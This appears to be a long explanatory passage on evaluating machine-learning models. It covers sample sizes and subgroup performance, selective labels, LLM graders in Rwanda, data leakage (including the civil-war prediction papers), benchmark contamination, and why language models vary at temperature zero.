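With p = 0.70 and n = 50, the margin of error is ±13 percentage points, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 57% to 83%. With n = 500, the margin is ±4 points. Ten times as many cases make the interval only about three times narrower, because the margin shrinks with the square root of n.

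For sensitivity, n is the number of true cases, not the number of people tested. At a prevalence of 2%, finding 500 rural cases requires testing about 25,000 rural patients, or about 125,000 people if the evaluator draws from the whole population without oversampling. If outcomes are already on record for everyone, the evaluator can draw cases and non-cases separately, which takes much less work.

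Some groups are too small for a precise result even if the evaluator tests every member. The honest course is then to publish the wide interval or state that performance in the group is unknown. Reporting "no significant difference between groups" is misleading, because with 50 cases a real gap of ten points would often go undetected.

### How averages have hidden group failures

Morales-Forero and colleagues tested whether skin-cancer models trained on HAM10000, a widely used image collection, work for darker skin. HAM10000 contains 10,015 images from Austria and Australia, about 5% of which show darker skin. It doesn't record patients' skin types, so nobody could use it to compare results by skin type. The team trained five standard neural networks on HAM10000 and tested them on 165 images from Bogotá, Colombia, of which 107 showed lighter skin and 58 darker skin, on a scale that dermatologists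 use.

The network ResNet50 had a PPV of 90% on lighter skin and 48% on darker skin, and the other four networks had similar gaps. Morales-Forero and colleagues conclude that the training data are racially biased. A low PPV means that a larger share of the flagged lesions are false alarms, but in their introduction they interpret it as a sign that the networks miss more cancers on darker skin. Missed cancers lower the sensitivity. ResNet50's sensitivity was 89% on lighter skin and 79% on darker skin, but the difference was not statistically significant. Another of the networks, MobileNetV2, had a higher sensitivity on darker skin.

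Most of the gap in PPV comes from prevalence. The published percentages imply the following counts for ResNet50:

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 107 | 58 |
| Malignant | 79 (74%) | 19 (33%) |
| Malignant and flagged | 70 | 15 |
| Benign and flagged | 8 | 16 |
| Sensitivity | 89% | 79% |
| Specificity | 71% | 59% |
| PPV | 90% | 48% |

If the network had been as sensitive and specific on darker skin as on lighter skin, its PPV on darker skin would still have been only about 60%, because far fewer of those lesions were malignant. The remaining 12 points reflect its lower sensitivity and specificity. These drops may be real, but with only 19 malignant images, the interval around the 79% sensitivity is about ±18 points. The images were also not a random sample of Colombian patients, and biopsies confirmed only some of the diagnoses. The study gives good reason to test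 such models on more patients with darker skin, but it does not establish how much worse the models perform on them.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an older study of three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female, found differences too large to explain in this way. In two existing test sets, fewer than 8% of the people were women with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined the skin types, and darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set.

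The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. If darker-skinned women made up 5% of a test set, a 34.7% error rate among them would add only 1.7 percentage points to the overall error rate. The comparison also depended on combining skin type with gender, because error rates for all women or all darker-skinned people would have understated the problem.

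The portraits are a good example of coverage without probability sampling. Politicians are not a random sample of any population, and their portraits have even lighting and a fixed pose, so the error rates don't estimate performance on ordinary photographs. But the rates show that the programs failed one group far more often than another on easy images.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the same portraits and found that the three companies had reduced their overall error by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women. Publicity probably contributed to the improvement, although the named companies also knew which test they would face. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*,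 *Gender Shades* also prompted the US standards institute NIST to start assessing face recognition by demographic group in late 2019.

The problem persisted in 2025, when the UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the program that police use to search a national database for faces from sources such as CCTV. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) appeared that December. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports that, at one of the lower settings, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women, so a single figure for Black people conceals the large difference between men and women.

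Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month. The version tested was old, and its maker told Biometric Update that later versions are much less biased. The Home Office responded that it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. That result is more reassuring if the new test included many people from each group.

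### Outcomes that nobody observed

In many domains, an earlier decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. A lender sees repayment only from the applicants it approved, and a court sees reoffending only among the defendants it released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025), for example, compares a statistical model with a pretrial risk tool only on defendants the court released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research showing that tests on approved borrowers misrepresent the accuracy and fairness of credit models for applicants in general.

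The distortion can reverse a model's ranking. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studied models that use an electrocardiogram (ECG) to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors can confirm the diagnosis only with an invasive test, passing a thin tube into the heart's arteries. Schubert and colleagues used data from emergency patients who had this test to train three models to predict who would soon need a stent or bypass operation. Among tested patients, the models' AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.77.

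They then applied the models to 65,854 emergency visits followed by neither the invasive test nor a stress test. Since nobody knew which of these patients had the syndrome, the team used major cardiac events in the next 30 days as a substitute outcome. AUROC was between 0.38 and 0.48, so patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events.

This happens because of how doctors choose whom to test. A patient with an alarming ECG often gets the test for that reason alone. A patient with a normal ECG gets it only if something else is worrying, such as severe chest pain or an abnormal blood result. Among tested patients, a normal ECG therefore suggests that the doctor saw other evidence of disease, and a model given only the ECG can learn to assign high risk to normal recordings. Among untested patients, this association disappears or reverses.

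The two sets of AUROCs are not directly comparable because the outcome changed, and some cardiac events had nothing to do with a missed diagnosis. The substitute outcome was still predictable. A model trained in another hospital to detect blocked arteries, which often leave visible traces on an ECG, achieved an AUROC of 0.71 on the same untested patients. A model trained on unstable angina, which often leaves no visible traces, achieved 0.31. Of the tenth of patients this second model scored lowest, 34.3% had an event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it scored highest.

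In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, reweighting did not solve the problem when the weights used only the information available to the model. It worked when the weights included everything that influenced the doctors' choice, but evaluators seldom have all of that information on record.

An evaluator who can't recover the missing outcomes can still calculate how much they could change the result. Suppose a lender approved 600 of 1,000 applicants. A new model flags 100 of the 600 as likely to default, and 40 of those 100 defaulted, a PPV of 40%. The model also flags 250 of the 400 rejected applicants. Its PPV among all applicants is therefore between 11% (40/350), if none of the 250 would have defaulted, and 83% (290/350), if all of them would have.

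The PPV range narrows to between 40% and 83% if we further assume that the flagged applicants whom the lender rejected would have defaulted at least as often as those it approved. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a method for comparing algorithms under every admissible assumption about the missing outcomes. According to the paper, scores from observed outcomes may overstate accuracy where it matters most, for instance if people who were denied bail would not have reoffended.

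A better solution is to observe some of the missing outcomes. A lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject, and a hospital could offer a test to a random sample of patients who would not normally get one. Each person then has a known chance of selection, so the usual weights apply. This costs money and can harm people, since some of the extra borrowers will default and some patients will undergo a needless procedure. The method is hardly an option for courts, because it would mean releasing defendants at random.

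Outcomes can also take years to observe, as *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) notes for loan repayment. Before the outcomes are known, a lender can compare how often the model selects people from each group, but this comparison does not show whether the selections were right.

Where no experiment is possible, experts can estimate what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such estimates to evaluate predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions can make it impossible to observe whether a patient would have recovered. It applies the standard measures to patients whose outcome is certain and evaluates the others separately against the experts' judgement, so readers can see how much of the evidence is opinion.

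### Who decides the right answer

Some reference labels require judgement, such as whether medical advice was sound, so the evaluator needs graders who understand the setting. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) examined whether large language models could replace local clinicians as graders in Rwanda. It used material from an earlier study, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, in which AI models and Rwandan clinicians answered questions from community health workers.

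Six general practitioners from a Rwandan district hospital graded about 3,000 answers to 524 questions. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including accuracy, possible harm, understanding of local context and demographic bias. Two clinicians graded each answer separately and then discussed any scores that differed by more than one point, with a third guiding the discussion. Five language models graded the same answers on the same criteria. Williams and colleagues counted a model as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

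The scores from Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the five models, were equivalent to the clinicians' on four of the 11 criteria. A weighted combination of models was equivalent on five. GPT-5 was too harsh on eight criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight. All the models gave almost every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, so an evaluator who relied on them would have missed the problems that the clinicians found in some answers. GPT-5 and MedGemma agreed with the clinicians clearly less on answers in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, than on answers in English, while GPT-OSS agreed more.

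The clinicians were not a perfect standard either. Their odds of giving a higher score were 2.65 times as great for answers written by people as for answers written by AI models. They could not resolve their disagreements on 18 items, which the team left out and which may have been among the hardest. The language models date from 2025 and used a single simple prompt, so newer models or better instructions might do better. The study included no clinicians from other countries, so it provides only indirect evidence about human graders from outside the setting.

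Language models can grade well when the task is narrow. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories and agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time. Where models work, their low cost is a strong reason to use them. In Rwanda, a grade from the most expensive model cost about 12 cents, while a clinician's grade cost $9.17. An evaluator can have local experts grade a random sample, check how often the model agrees with them on each criterion, and use the model only for the criteria on which it does.

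The evaluator should also decide what information the graders may see. A planned study in Rwanda, *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, will have panels of three local doctors judge each referral twice. They will first read only the consultation transcript, to judge whether the referral was reasonable at the time. Later they will also see what happened to the patient over the following days, to judge whether the referral turned out to be correct.

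### Why representation matters most in sensitive domains

A random, well-labelled sample costs far more than a file of old cases, and for many uses of machine learning the expense would be hard to justify. The argument for paying it in sensitive domains has four premises:

1. A model can perform much worse for one group than for others, and the overall score will barely change if the group is small in the test set.
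2. The outcomes on record for disadvantaged groups are often less complete or less accurate.
3. Each error can seriously harm a person, who often can't avoid the decision, notice the error or get it corrected.
4. Organisations rely on test scores when they decide whether to use a model.

If all four are true, an unrepresentative test set can lead an organisation to adopt a model that repeatedly harms one group without anyone noticing. The conclusion is weaker for a film recommender, because a bad recommendation does little damage and users ignore it.

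The premise about records is the least certain, because the errors can go in either direction. People with poor access to care have fewer recorded diagnoses than they should, while people in heavily policed districts may have more recorded arrests than others who behave the same way. Either error makes the test less reliable for the group concerned, and the argument holds without this premise if the others are true. The premise about test scores is only partly true, since organisations also consider cost and convenience, but a good score makes a decision to go ahead much easier to defend.

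A model with unequal error rates is not necessarily worse than the people or rules it would replace. Doctors and loan officers may also make more mistakes with some groups than with others. The evaluator should therefore report how those people or rules perform on the same groups.

### The objection that perfect representation is impossible

No test set can represent a population in every respect. Camacho gives the example of a blood test meant to work for all people, whatever their sex, ancestry or location, and in any laboratory. Gathering a sample that covers all this variation would be difficult, expensive or unrealistic. One could conclude that nobody can meet a requirement for representative data, and that evaluators should use whatever data they have.

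An evaluator can estimate performance from an imperfect test set, and can often calculate how much a gap could change the estimate. Suppose the health service's register omits 3% of the people with kidney disease. Even if the model missed every one of them, its sensitivity in the whole population would fall only from 87.6% to 85.0%. If the register omitted 30%, sensitivity could be as low as 61% in the worst case, and the service would need to find some of these people before relying on the result. The EU's AI Act likewise requires data to be "sufficiently representative" rather than perfectly so.

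Camacho's answer is to choose a practical definition of the population, select a test set that represents it, and report what is missing. The health service could limit its claim to registered adults in its own region and leave other regions to later tests. Such a limit protects people only if the organisation keeps to it when using the model. If a developer tests a model on adults and then sells it for use on children, the test set still doesn't represent the people concerned.

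Narrowing the claim also disadvantages the people left out. Genetic research has relied heavily on people of European ancestry, and Camacho points out that models in this field often have the same gap in their training and test data. Testing then can't show how badly the model performs for anyone else. If developers keep limiting their claims to the populations they already have data on, other groups will either go without useful models or get untested ones. An organisation that cannot yet test a model on a group should keep its existing procedure for that group and start collecting the cases it needs.

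## Keeping the test data out of the model's development

Even a representative test set gives a false result if information from it reaches the model before the test. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort this problem, called leakage, into eight types. Four come from poor separation of training and test data, and one from predictors the model should not have. The other three arise when the test cases differ from the cases the claim is about, because they come from the wrong period, are related to the training cases, or are an unrepresentative sample, as when a study of autism leaves out borderline cases.

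Some types of leakage do far more damage than others. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, analysed 2,047 public datasets both with and without deliberate errors and compared the AUROCs. All the datasets were tables of numbers and categories, so the results may not hold for images or text.

### Test data that influence the model

The most basic error is to have no test set and score the model on its own training data. A program that looks up the most similar past case would then nearly always be right, because it would find the case itself. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a list kept by Kapoor and Narayanan, includes a 2001 review of 15 papers on family relations, none of which had a separate test set.

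Leakage can also occur during preprocessing, when analysts prepare the data for training, for example by rescaling numbers or filling gaps. If they preprocess all the data at once, the test cases influence the model. Roth found that rescaling all the data together had practically no effect on AUROC. Oversampling, which adds copies of cases with the rarer outcome, is much riskier. If analysts do it before splitting the data, copies of the same case can end up in both the training and test data. Oversampling before the split raised AUROC by an average of 0.07 in datasets with 2,000 rows and 0.25 in datasets with 50.

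Feature selection, or choosing which predictors to use, causes leakage if the choice draws on the test cases. A standard textbook demonstration uses 50 invented people, half of them with a disease, and 5,000 random numbers per person that have nothing to do with the disease. No model can do better than guessing, so the true error rate is 50%. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Using all 50 people, pick the 100 predictors that correlate most strongly with the disease.
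2. Divide the people into five groups of ten.
3. Using only the 100 predictors, give each person in one group the diagnosis of the most similar person in the other four groups.
4. Repeat this for every group and average the error rates.

Steps 2 to 4 are a form of cross-validation, which is popular for small datasets because it uses every case for testing once. Over 50 simulations, the average error rate was 3%.

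With 5,000 random predictors, some will correlate with the disease by chance. Because the analyst chose these predictors using all 50 people, the correlation also holds in the people set aside for testing. In a random group of ten, the chosen predictors had an average correlation of about 0.28 with the disease, when it should have been about zero. The solution is to repeat step 1 in every round, using only the 40 people outside the test group. Stanford University's *K-fold cross-validation* describes a similar simulation in which the correct order gave an error rate close to 50%.

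The demonstration is extreme because it has 100 predictors for every person. Roth found that the same mistake had a negligible effect in typical tabular datasets, but raised AUROC by 0.018 on average in 49 datasets with more than one predictor for every ten cases. The mistake is therefore more dangerous in genetics, where a study may measure thousands of genes in a few dozen patients.

Duplicates cause leakage when one copy of a case is in the training data and another is in the test set. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, a comparison of models that classify brain tumours in MRI scans, trained the same models on the same images with two splits. Accuracy was about 3 to 8 percentage points higher when copies of an image, or images of one patient, could appear in both the training and test data. The choice of split made little difference for the 750 images with no copy or same-patient image in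 the training data. An earlier version of the study estimated the effect at less than half a percentage point, partly because its search missed some duplicates.

Models that can memorise single cases gain the most from duplicates. In Roth's experiments, decision trees gained more than logistic regression, which combines weighted predictors into a probability. Their gains differed by 0.011 when 5% of the rows were duplicates and by 0.064 when 30% were. Leakage can therefore make a complex model look better than a simple one when it isn't.

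### Predictors that give away the answer

A predictor is illegitimate if its value would not be known when the prediction is made, or if it already reveals the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. Antibiotic orders can similarly reveal the outcome in a sepsis model.

The data file doesn't mark such a column as a problem, so the evaluator needs help from someone who knows how staff fill in the records. For example, a clerk may enter a diagnosis code after discharge but file it under the date of admission. The evaluator can check for this by writing down when each predictor becomes available and comparing that with the moment of prediction in the claim.

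### Test cases from the wrong time or the same people

If a model is meant to predict the future, every test case should be later than the training cases. If a lender randomly splits ten years of loans that span a recession, the model learns from loans made during the recession and is tested on loans made just before it. No lender could have had that information when making the earlier loans. In Roth's comparison, ignoring dates raised AUROC by 0.023 on average in datasets with genuine dates, but hardly at all in those where the data didn't change over time. The software engineering review on Princeton University's list found this kind of leakage in 11 of 58 papers.

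Splitting related cases between the training and test data can inflate accuracy. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which Yagis and colleagues trained models on slices of brain scans. Accuracy was 94% when slices from the same person could appear in both the training and test data, and 66% when they could not. A model can learn to recognise a person from head position or scanner noise, and then repeat that person's diagnosis.

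Recordings from wearable sensors have the same problem. In *Trustworthy Stress Detection from Wearable Sensor Signals for Preventive Anxiety Monitoring*, two standard methods scored 96–100% on macro-F1, a measure that combines sensitivity and PPV across classes. Their scores fell by 28 to 59 points when the test included only people whose recordings were not used in training.

Test cases can be related to the training cases if the claim is about such related cases. A clinic that will use a model only on its current patients can test it on their later records, but the result doesn't apply to new patients.

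### The civil-war predictions

Kapoor and Narayanan studied how leakage affects research that predicts civil wars. They found 12 recent papers that tested their predictions on separate data and shared code and data. They found errors only in the four that claimed complex machine-learning models were better than logistic regression. All four had appeared in leading journals of political science or international relations.

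The first of the four was by Muchlinski and colleagues (2016), who used a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Their test data lacked more than 95% of the values, and 70 of the 90 predictors had no values at all. They filled the gaps with a program that estimated missing values partly from the outcome, which was whether a war had begun. The test predictors therefore contained information about the answers.

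The filled-in values for peaceful cases fell within a narrow range. A random forest can learn such a range, but the logistic regression models could not, because their predicted risk only rises or only falls as a predictor increases. Two published critiques of the paper overlooked the error.

Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) reused a dataset whose missing values Muchlinski and colleagues had already filled in. Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019) made a different mistake by predicting from other researchers' counts of civil wars in progress, which are nearly the same as the outcome. The table shows the best complex model and the best logistic regression from each of the first three papers, and the two models that Kaufman, Kraft and Sen compared.

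| Paper | Measure | Complex model with leakage | Complex model corrected | Logistic regression with leakage | Logistic regression corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | AUROC | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | AUROC | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen | Accuracy | 99.0% | 97.4% | 98.7% | 97.2% |

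Wang's model still scored 0.01 higher than logistic regression, but when Kapoor and Narayanan trained the models on the years before 1988 and tested them on the rest, it scored 0.77 and logistic regression scored 0.80. In the data of Kaufman, Kraft and Sen, predicting that each country would repeat the previous year's outcome was right 97.5% of the time, slightly more often than either model.

The corrected figures are uncertain too. Muchlinski and colleagues' test data included only 19 outbreaks of war, and Kapoor and Narayanan don't defend using data with so many gaps. Better data might still show an advantage for complex models, but these four papers don't provide evidence of one.

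### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 paper drew on 22 earlier papers that had found leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, Princeton University's list had grown to 41 such papers across 30 fields, with 648 affected papers. These counts cover only known cases, so they don't show what share of all research has the problem. They are probably too low, because most reviewers read only a paper's text, not its code.

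Later reviews of single fields report how often leakage occurs. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* examined 95 papers on detecting schizophrenia from electrical activity in the brain. It found leakage from how the data were split in 41 papers and from feature selection in 34. Both occurred in 14 papers, so 61 of the 95 had at least one. The median of the highest reported accuracies was 97% for analyses with leakage and 86% for those without. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the studies.

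According to *scicode-lint* (2026), van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025) found procedures consistent with leakage in 45% of the MRI studies in a meta-analysis. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* reviewed 44 studies, and only two met all three of its conditions for credible results.

*Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* is more favourable, rating 85 of 91 studies at low risk of leakage. Almost all described their split clearly, and most kept patients or hospitals separate. But the ratings rely on what the studies reported, and the review warns that unclear preprocessing or feature selection could hide subtler leakage. Studies in this field may now split their data better, but the review can't show that the other errors have become rarer.

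### Using the same test set repeatedly

A team can also overfit a test set without ever training on it, by testing many models and keeping the best. Suppose every model a team builds has a true accuracy of 80%, and the test set has 1,000 people. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, is:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000) = 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points

If the scores vary independently, the best of ten will be about 1.54 standard errors too high on average, or 81.9%. The best of 100 will be about 2.51 standard errors too high, or 83.2%. With only 100 people in the test set, the standard error is 4 points and the best of ten averages 86.2%. Real models tend to make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller.

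Roth measured the effect of keeping the best score by running the same method with ten random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random steps. Keeping the best of the ten scores raised AUROC by 0.137 with 50 rows of data, 0.056 with 1,000 and 0.005 with 10,000. Keeping the best of ten model configurations, rather than one picked at random, raised it by 0.040 on average. That gain was only partly luck, because some configurations really were better. It was still 0.039 with 10,000 rows, where chance has little influence.

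Smaller choices made using the test data also count as development. *Design Patterns for the Development and Implementation of Bioacoustic Deep Learning Recognizers*, a guide to models that identify animals from sound, warns against choosing the decision threshold that gives the best result on the test data. In Roth's experiments, using the test score to decide when to stop training raised AUROC by 0.008.

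A whole research field can overfit a shared test set in the same way, though this is hard to prove. Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by following the original method as closely as they could. The accuracy of existing models fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Roth takes this drop as evidence of damage from years of reuse. Recht and colleagues thought it more likely that the new photographs were slightly harder, because models that did better on the old set also did better on the new one. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise cite the result as an example of how a slight change in the data can affect a score.

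### Test questions in the training text of language models

Large language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the internet, which may include published test questions and their answers. This form of duplication, called contamination, is harder to prevent than others because outsiders seldom know what the training text contained. Medical datasets with public labels carry the same risk when used to test how well a language model classifies patients.

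Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 200 of them were in the training text. If the model answers 95% of those correctly but only 60% of the others, its score is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%. Removing exact copies from the training text might not bring the score down to 60%, because translations and discussions of the questions can also reveal the answers.

An evaluator with access to the training text can search it for the test questions. Without that access, the evaluator may be able to examine the probability that the model assigns to each word of a question. Text from the training data tends to contain fewer words with a very low probability. This is only indirect evidence, since a new question in ordinary wording can also have few such words.

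A more direct test is to write new questions after the model's training has ended and compare its scores on the old and new sets. In the example, the model would score about 60% on equally difficult new questions. But the score can also drop because the new questions are harder, as in the dispute over ImageNet. The evaluator can check this with an older model whose training ended before the original questions came out. If that model scores the same on both sets, difficulty is unlikely to explain the drop.

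### How to keep the test set separate

The search for duplicates has to cover the whole dataset, so it comes before the split, but every other step should come after it. The split should reproduce the difference between the conditions in which the model is developed and the conditions in which it will be used. If the model will assess new people, all of a person's records should be on the same side of the split. If it will be used at new hospitals or branches, the test set should consist of whole sites. If it predicts the future, the test cases should be later than the development cases.

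A split by date must also allow for the time it takes to learn the outcomes. Suppose a lender predicts default within 12 months and tests the model on loans made from January 2026. It should train only on loans made before January 2025, because at the start of the test period it would not yet know how later loans had turned out.

These rules reduce the data available for training and testing. Suppose ten hospitals each contribute the same number of patients per year for five years, and the evaluator wants to test on later patients at new hospitals. Holding back two hospitals and the last year leaves 64% of the data for training (eight hospitals for four years) and 4% for the test (two hospitals for one year). The evaluator can't use the other 32% for either purpose, but can use it for secondary checks, such as a test on later patients at the original hospitals.

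After the split, someone outside the development team should lock the test set away. The developers then fit every step, including filling in missing values and choosing predictors, on the training data alone and apply these steps unchanged to the test cases. Locking the test set takes little effort, but the developers can no longer look at the test cases to find out why a model fails. If someone has to open the set to correct labels, the evaluator should record the reason and rescore every model.

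The next safeguard is to limit how often anyone can request a score. In the example with 1,000 people, the best of five scores would average 81.5%, compared with 83.2% for the best of 100. Roth proposes the strictest limit, a single use. Developers then get almost no feedback from the test and need good validation data instead. Dwork and colleagues (2015) developed an alternative that permits repeated use with a guaranteed level of accuracy. It adds random noise to the results, which makes each one less precise.

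Finally, the evaluator can withhold the labels. Developers receive only the predictors, send back their predictions, and get a score. If the inputs are images or text that an expert can judge, developers could still label the cases themselves, which is one reason the US standards institute NIST also keeps its test images secret. Such a service needs funding for staff and computers. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend secret test sets for scientific research where possible, but note that public rankings can lead researchers to pursue one accuracy measure and neglect everything else.

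### Signs of leakage in a finished report

A reader who has only the published report can look for descriptions like these:

| What the report describes | Possible problem |
|---|---|
| More images or recordings than people, split at random | The same people are on both sides |
| Filling gaps, copying rare cases or choosing predictors before the split | Test cases influenced the model |
| Records from several years, split at random | The model learned from later cases |
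| One predictor that accounts for most of the performance | The predictor gives away the outcome |
| Many models compared, but no validation data | The team chose the winner by its test score |
| A complex model far ahead of simple ones on a small dataset | The model memorised cases or errors in the data |

*On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) adds three possible signs of leakage: unusually high accuracy, very smooth learning curves and categories that the model never confuses. An easy task can produce the same results, so these signs justify further investigation but don't prove leakage.

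Some leakage cannot be detected by reading a paper. According to Princeton University's page, this was true of the errors in the civil-war papers. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore ask researchers to fill in a "model info sheet" with 21 questions, such as how they handled duplicates and why each predictor is legitimate. They report that the sheet would have exposed the errors in all four papers, but acknowledge that nobody can verify the answers without the data and code.

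A reader who has the code can run automatic checks. Roth describes a program by Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković (2025) that traces training and test data through an analysis, and 93% of its warnings were correct. A reader who also has the data can randomly shuffle the outcomes among the people and repeat the whole analysis, including preprocessing and feature selection. The AUROC should then average close to 0.5, and a clearly higher value means that information about the test outcomes is reaching the model. Shuffling doesn't detect predictors that reveal the outcome, because it also breaks their link with the outcome. To find those, the reader has to check when each value was entered in the record.

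## Measuring how much the result varies when the test is repeated

Even if a test set is representative and the developers never saw it, the score might have been different with other patients, another random seed or a busier server. An evaluator who doesn't know how much the score usually varies can't tell whether a model passed because it is good enough or by chance.

### What can vary

| Source of variation | Can the evaluator remove it? | How to measure it |
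|---|---|---|
| Sample of cases | No, but more cases reduce it | Calculate a standard error from the scores |
| Training seed | Only by limiting the claim to one finished model | Retrain with several seeds |
| Random sampling of outputs | Sometimes, by fixing the seed | Run each case several times |
| Wording of the prompt | Yes, by fixing the wording | Test several reasonable wordings |
| Software and model version | Yes on the evaluator's own computers, often not on a vendor's service | Rerun some cases after each update |
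| Hardware and batch size (the number of requests a computer processes together) | Only with special software or more precise arithmetic | Rerun with other hardware and batch sizes |

Fixing a test condition, such as the prompt, makes a score easier to repeat, but the score then applies only to that condition. A clinic that will always use the same prompt can test that prompt alone, but one where doctors will type their own questions should test a sample of wordings. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on tests of 14 models, reports that AI agents often cope with technical faults such as timeouts but can fail when someone rewords a request without changing its meaning.

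A training seed determines things like a neural network's starting values and the order of its training cases. Someone testing one finished model can ignore the seed, but a lender that retrains its model every quarter needs to know how much the next version is likely to differ. Fixing the seed may not be enough to get the same model twice. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), earlier studies found that low-level differences in how computers run the training can change the result about as much as a new seed.

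Agents are language models that take actions, such as searching a database or running code, so their results also depend on the outside systems they use. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that fixing the random seed doesn't stop a webpage from changing. An evaluator can replay recorded responses from these systems, but the test then doesn't show how the agent handles live ones.

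### Why a language model can vary at temperature zero

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the temperature setting is above zero, the program draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer each time. Many evaluations rely on this, but in practice the answer can change.

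The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) has an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format that many language models use. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 gives a result that rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also gives 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding that to 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.

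A model's probabilities come from long sums, which the computer splits into parts. How it splits them can depend on the batch size, and a commercial service sets the batch size according to how many people are using it. The model can therefore give slightly different probabilities for the same question at busy and quiet times.

The difference usually has no effect because one token is much more probable than the rest, but it can change which token is chosen when the top two are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setting, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two answers diverged from that point. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reproducibility* that probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably between runs, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. Long answers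 are more likely to diverge because they contain more points where two tokens could be nearly tied.

Willison (2025) quotes a post by the company Thinking Machines Lab that rejects a common explanation for the varying answers, arguing that they are not mainly caused by the parallel parts of a graphics processor (GPU) finishing in an unpredictable order. Most models run without any operation whose result depends on which part finishes first, and services that use other kinds of processor have the same problem. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that some software contains such operations, but it also treats varying batches as a primary reason. An evaluator who controls the computer and repeats exactly the same batches may therefore get identical answers, but a customer of a shared service can't control the batches.

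LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) measured how much a small model's output varied over 50 trials of one prompt with different batch sizes. The model produced three or four different outputs, depending on the software settings, but only one when the software added numbers in the same order regardless of batch size.

Changing the GPUs or the batch size can change a model's score. Yuan and colleagues tested four small models at temperature zero with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Across the 12 settings, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 1.04 points on the 500 problems of MATH500. The AIME'24 figure is so large partly because the set has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. When the team used FP32, a 32-bit format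 with much smaller rounding errors, the standard deviation fell to zero on AIME'24 and 0.12 points on MATH500.

### These questions, or all questions like them

A test of a language model usually consists of a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things that a benchmark score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model performs on exactly these questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would perform on all questions similar to them.

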